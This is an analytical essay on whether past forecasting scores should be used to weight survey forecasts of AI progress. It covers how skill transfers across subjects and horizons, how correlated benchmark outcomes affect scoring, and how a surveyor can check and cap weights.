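QuALITY is the only question here on which the groups' forecasts differed by more than the best group's error. On the other resolved questions, the forecasts were closer to each other than to the result, and all the groups erred in the same direction. On the January 2026 FrontierMath question, asking experts instead of the public would have reduced the error from 14 points to 10. Asking superforecasters as well would have changed little, because their forecast was nearly the same as the experts'.

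## When a reliability estimate holds for AI milestones

Scores for individual respondents might improve AI forecasts more than choosing the best group does, but a surveyor calculates them from resolved questions and applies them to a milestone that may be years away. The scores remain useful if the milestone resembles those questions in subject and horizon, if the questions' outcomes were independent enough to separate skill from luck, and if the respondents still forecast as they did then.

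### From one subject to another

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* compared experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialties. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts' scores in the two settings had a correlation of 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination (giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't). An expert whose calibration is one standard deviation above average in their own field should be about 0.4 standard deviations above average outside it. Luck affects both scores, so lasting skill is probably somewhat more strongly correlated across the two settings.

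A reliability estimate based on geopolitical questions may hold less well for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests why. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for present circumstances. On AI, it may have worked better to reason from one big idea, such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power), although that approach usually does worse on other subjects. If so, a high score on geopolitics partly measures a habit that makes AI forecasts less accurate.

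Skill at forecasting benchmarks may not extend to forecasting AI's economic effects either. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in AI Digest's survey about 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too low for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She forecast revenue of $17 billion a year and the median respondent forecast $16 billion, but the result was about $30 billion. Even if a surveyor had known her final rank in advance and used her revenue forecast instead of the median, the error would have fallen only from about $14 billion to about $13 billion.

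About half of Cotra's error came from the survey's outdated baseline. With the correct baseline, the growth she expected would have given a forecast of $24 billion.

Todd made the opposite pair of errors. His FrontierMath forecasts were too low, and he thinks his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. A surveyor could not have used either forecaster's benchmark errors to decide which way to adjust that person's revenue forecast.

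The ranges in AI Digest's survey show a similar gap. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained it, which looks like excellent calibration, but on revenue only 58% did. However, all 111 revenue ranges were for the same outcome, so the low figure might be due to one surprising year rather than a general weakness on economic questions.

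AI systems' forecasting records also vary by subject. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) scores them on an index where higher is better, and the average across models runs from 49.1 on culture to 63.2 on health. Some of this spread must come from differences in question difficulty. Access to a news archive and web search helped most on technology, health and culture, but lowered one model's geopolitics score by 4.8 points. A surveyor should therefore test an AI system on AI questions, with the tools it will have in the survey.

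Forecasters who are good at one kind of question may not be good at another, even within one subject. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested how well models forecast scientific advances. The models scored 0.48 on the timing of advances in AI, compared with 0.20 to 0.29 in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. They were close to chance in every field at judging whether an advance would happen at all. LEAP's AGI question requires both judgements, so a good record on dates would be little evidence that a forecaster can judge whether AGI will arrive.

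### Twenty benchmarks with one cause

Suppose a survey asks about scores on 20 benchmarks a year ahead, and progress over the year turns out to be either fast or slow. In a fast year, scores average 10 points above the existing trend, and in a slow year 10 points below it. Ten of the benchmarks always do 5 points better than the year's average, and the other ten do 5 points worse. All the numbers are invented.

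Respondent A always expects fast progress, and respondent C always expects slow progress. Respondent B has no view about the pace but has a fair idea of which benchmarks will do better than the rest. The table gives the average squared errors.

| Respondent | Forecast relative to trend | Fast year | Slow year | Pace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 on every benchmark | 25 | 425 | 25 |
| B | +3 on the stronger ten, −3 on the weaker ten | 104 | 104 | 4 |
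| C | −10 on every benchmark | 425 | 25 | 25 |

A comes first in a fast year and last in a slow one, and C does the reverse. If fast and slow years are equally likely, A and C each have an expected error of 225 in the next year, more than twice B's, although B never comes first. Adding another 200 benchmarks from the same year would not change the ranking.

Real benchmarks do not depend entirely on one cause. If the luck on any two questions has a correlation of c, then n questions carry as much information about a respondent as

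n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. Twenty questions are worth 1.1 independent questions if c is 0.9, and 1.9 if c is 0.5.

Nobody has measured c for AI forecasts, but there are signs that it is high. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly correlated with their scores on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect the same general capability. A single announcement can also raise the top scores on several benchmarks at once, as OpenAI's o3 announcement did for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath while the survey was open. The median FrontierMath forecast went from about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement to about 10% above it afterwards. Cotra had registered her forecasts a week before the announcement, so she could not take it into account.

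A surveyor can remove the effect of pace from the scores. The average squared error over a set of benchmarks is exactly

(average error)² + variance of the errors around that average.

The first term measures how wrong the respondent was about the general pace. The second, in the last column of the table, measures how well the respondent predicted which benchmarks would run ahead of the others. B has the lowest value in both fast and slow years. With 20 benchmarks, the surveyor has up to 19 independent pieces of evidence about the second skill and only one about the first. The benchmarks need a common scale, or those with the largest movements will dominate.

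Scores that remove the pace of progress leave out what matters most for many milestones. B can help judge whether AI will master mathematics before robotics, but the date of AGI depends mainly on the pace, which B knows nothing about. The surveyor also can't use these scores to distinguish someone who had good reasons to expect a fast year from someone who expects one every year. That requires data from years with different rates of progress.

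This limit underlies a disagreement, reported in Astral Codex Ten, over why recent AI forecasts were too low. Some experts see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. They argue that AI capabilities rise together, so the misses from 2022 to 2026 may be "one big correlated failure", and later forecasts should do better. Others think the usual methods fail on AI. A surveyor who accepts the first view should hardly penalise forecasters who were too low, while one who accepts the second should give them much less weight. More benchmark results from the same years cannot settle which view is right. A slowdown in AI progress would help, because it would show whether those who had forecast fast progress noticed the change.

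A respondent can also show skill by forecasting faster change than the crowd on some questions and slower change on others. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than the median forecast. Their high ranks did not come only from expecting everything to move fast. Their worst results came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

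### From months to decades

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most direct attempt so far to connect short-run accuracy with long-run views about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions did not correlate significantly with the probabilities they gave for catastrophes by 2100.

This correlation was between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs. Long-run accuracy can't be measured yet because those questions have not resolved. Short-run skill might still predict who is right about them. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 3%, two skilled forecasters say 2% and 4%, and two unskilled ones say 1% and 5%. Both pairs average 3%, so skill has no correlation with the size of the forecast, but the skilled forecasters are closer to the best estimate.

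Luck in the short-run scores may also hide a modest relationship. If half the variance in those scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.20 would show up as about 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Given this finding, weighting people by these scores would probably change the combined forecast of long-run risk very little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters still disagreed after four months of discussion, which hardly moved either group despite incentives to share their best arguments.

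The next group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Once these questions resolve, the institute can correlate short-run accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years, though the outcomes of the AI questions will again all depend on the same course of AI progress.

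Skill at predicting other people's answers is no substitute for evidence that an expert's own forecasts are reliable. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about machines with subjective experience, found this skill unrelated to most of the respondents' beliefs, although better predictors tended to expect faster growth once such machines exist. The survey measured the skill with only two questions, and according to the paper, a high score may just reflect knowledge of who else was in the sample.

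Evidence from other fields suggests that some forecasting skill persists over longer horizons. In Tetlock's book, experts' scores on short-term questions correlated with their scores on long-term ones, at 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. But most of the questions resolved within five years.

A small part of the project ran for much longer. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three horizons.

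| Topic | Specialists | Generalists | Average rise in Brier score per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Extending the forecast from 5 to 25 years added about 0.04 to the Brier score on nuclear powers and 0.10 on borders, so accuracy fell faster on borders, where specialists had no advantage. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to comments on the study, reports that the specialists' advantage on nuclear powers grew with the horizon. Over 25 years, specialists gave a higher probability to a country that became a declared nuclear power than to one that didn't in 97% of comparisons, compared with 89% for generalists.

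These results are encouraging but rest on little evidence. Only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. They also deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance, whereas AI capabilities change fast. A surveyor can still use the study's approach to test whether AI experts have an advantage on questions one or two years ahead before paying extra for their views on 2040.

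Long-range forecasts of technology would be a closer comparison, but few researchers have scored any. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) found that most accuracy studies cover horizons of three to five years. One long-range assessment counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so a 20-year forecast could miss by six years and still count. Open Philanthropy adds that old forecasts are often too imprecise to check, or depend on data that nobody collects any more.

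Comparing long-running questions with short-running ones can also mislead. On the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook, niplav found that forecasts made long before a question resolved were generally less accurate than later ones. Yet a question's total duration had almost no correlation with accuracy, perhaps because people ask different things about the distant future. A surveyor who wants to know how fast forecasting skill declines with horizon should therefore ask the same question at several horizons, as LEAP does with FrontierMath.

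### Respondents who change

A score measures a forecaster's past skill, which may differ from their current skill. Todd joined LEAP's panel in August 2025 and says that by the end of the year he had corrected two mistakes in how he extended trends, after which his forecasts became more accurate. Weighting all his answers equally would understate his current skill, but counting only recent answers would leave fewer outcomes to score, so luck would affect the result more.

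Cotra's errors changed direction within a year. Her forecasts were too high on most benchmarks in 2025. In January 2026 she forecast that by December AI would be able to do software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, with a 50% success rate. Weeks later a new model reached an estimated 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66). In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* she called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She had also expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% by the end of 2026, but the best model reached 94% in September. A surveyor who lowered her 2026 forecasts to correct for her 2025 errors would have made them less accurate.

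By then Cotra was also working at METR, which produces the task-length measurements. A respondent's old score doesn't reflect the effects of a new job, which can give them better information on one topic and can also oblige them to skip questions on it.

People who leave the panel or skip questions also distort the record. All of AI Digest's questions were optional. The first benchmark question drew 380 answers and the revenue question 317, but only 111 people, about a quarter of all respondents, gave a valid range for revenue. If those who felt unsure were more likely to skip the range, the rest of the panel was less well calibrated than the 58% suggests. On a monthly panel, only people who keep answering build long records, and their scores may not hold for newcomers or for the lab staff who seldom join.

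### Skill weights or equal weights

The case for weighting by skill is that partial transfer is still transfer. All four of the correlations from Tetlock's book are positive, and equal weights would ignore them. A respondent's expected lead on a new kind of question is roughly

observed lead × shrinkage factor × transfer correlation,

where the last term is the correlation between lasting skill on the old questions and on the new ones. The formula assumes that skill varies as much on both. With invented values of 0.06 Brier points for the observed lead, 0.5 for the shrinkage factor and 0.5 for the transfer correlation, the expected lead is 0.015. That is small, but using it costs nothing once the scores exist. Weighting also reduces the influence of careless respondents, whose errors have little to do with the pace of AI progress.

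The case for equal weights is that a short track record may mostly show who guessed the pace of progress correctly. If half of a panel expects fast progress and gives a milestone an 80% chance by 2030, while the other half expects slow progress and gives it 20%, equal weights produce a forecast of 50%. After a fast year, the first half has better scores, and a surveyor who gives it three times the weight of the second gets 65%. This change improves the expected Brier score only if the milestone's true chance is above 57.5%, halfway between 50% and 65%. A surveyor who uses the unequal weights therefore assumes that fast progress will continue. That assumption may be right, but forecasting scores on last year's benchmarks are poor evidence for it, and readers of the survey won't see that the surveyor has made it.

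Both arguments can be right if the surveyor separates the two kinds of skill. Members of each camp agree about the pace, so differences in their scores reflect other things, and modest skill weights make sense within the camp. The surveyor can then weight the camps using evidence about the pace itself, such as spending on chips and the length of past trends, and publish the result alongside an equally weighted one. If there are no clear camps, the surveyor can achieve something similar by weighting experts by their scores with the effect of pace removed. Until a panel has lived through both fast and slow periods, equal weights between camps are the safer default.

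### Checks for the surveyor

A surveyor can test most of this on the panel's own data, starting by ranking respondents on the questions resolved so far and checking how well the ranking predicts their accuracy on the next wave to resolve. The ranking must use only what was known when the next wave's answers came in. The correlation has a standard error of about 0.14 with 50 respondents, so a result of 0.2 could easily be luck. With 277 respondents, the standard error is 0.06. The surveyor should repeat the test with the pace removed, because two waves from the same fast period will tend to produce the same ranking even if nobody has any other skill.

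Next, the surveyor can hold out a topic by calculating weights from capability questions, for example, applying them to questions about revenue or adoption, and comparing the resulting forecasts with equally weighted ones. If the weights help only on the topic that produced them, the surveyor should use them only there. The same test works for horizons, with weights from one-year questions applied to three-year ones. Both tests need several held-out outcomes with different causes, since a single revenue figure can make any set of weights look good or bad.

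Respondents should also have to beat simple trend extrapolations. The surveyor should publish more than one before each wave closes and score them like any other respondent, because the choice of trend can decide the result, as it did on FrontierMath. A respondent who beats none of them over several periods has given no reason for extra weight, however well they rank among the other respondents.

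Finally, the surveyor should cap the weight of any one respondent. If individual errors are independent and equally large, a weighted average is as precise as an equal average of

1 / (sum of the squared weights)

people. In a panel of 50 where one person has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, that comes to about four people. Capping the top weight at 10% raises it to 38. The cap gives up part of the gain if the favourite really is exceptional, but it limits the damage if that person was only right about one fast year.
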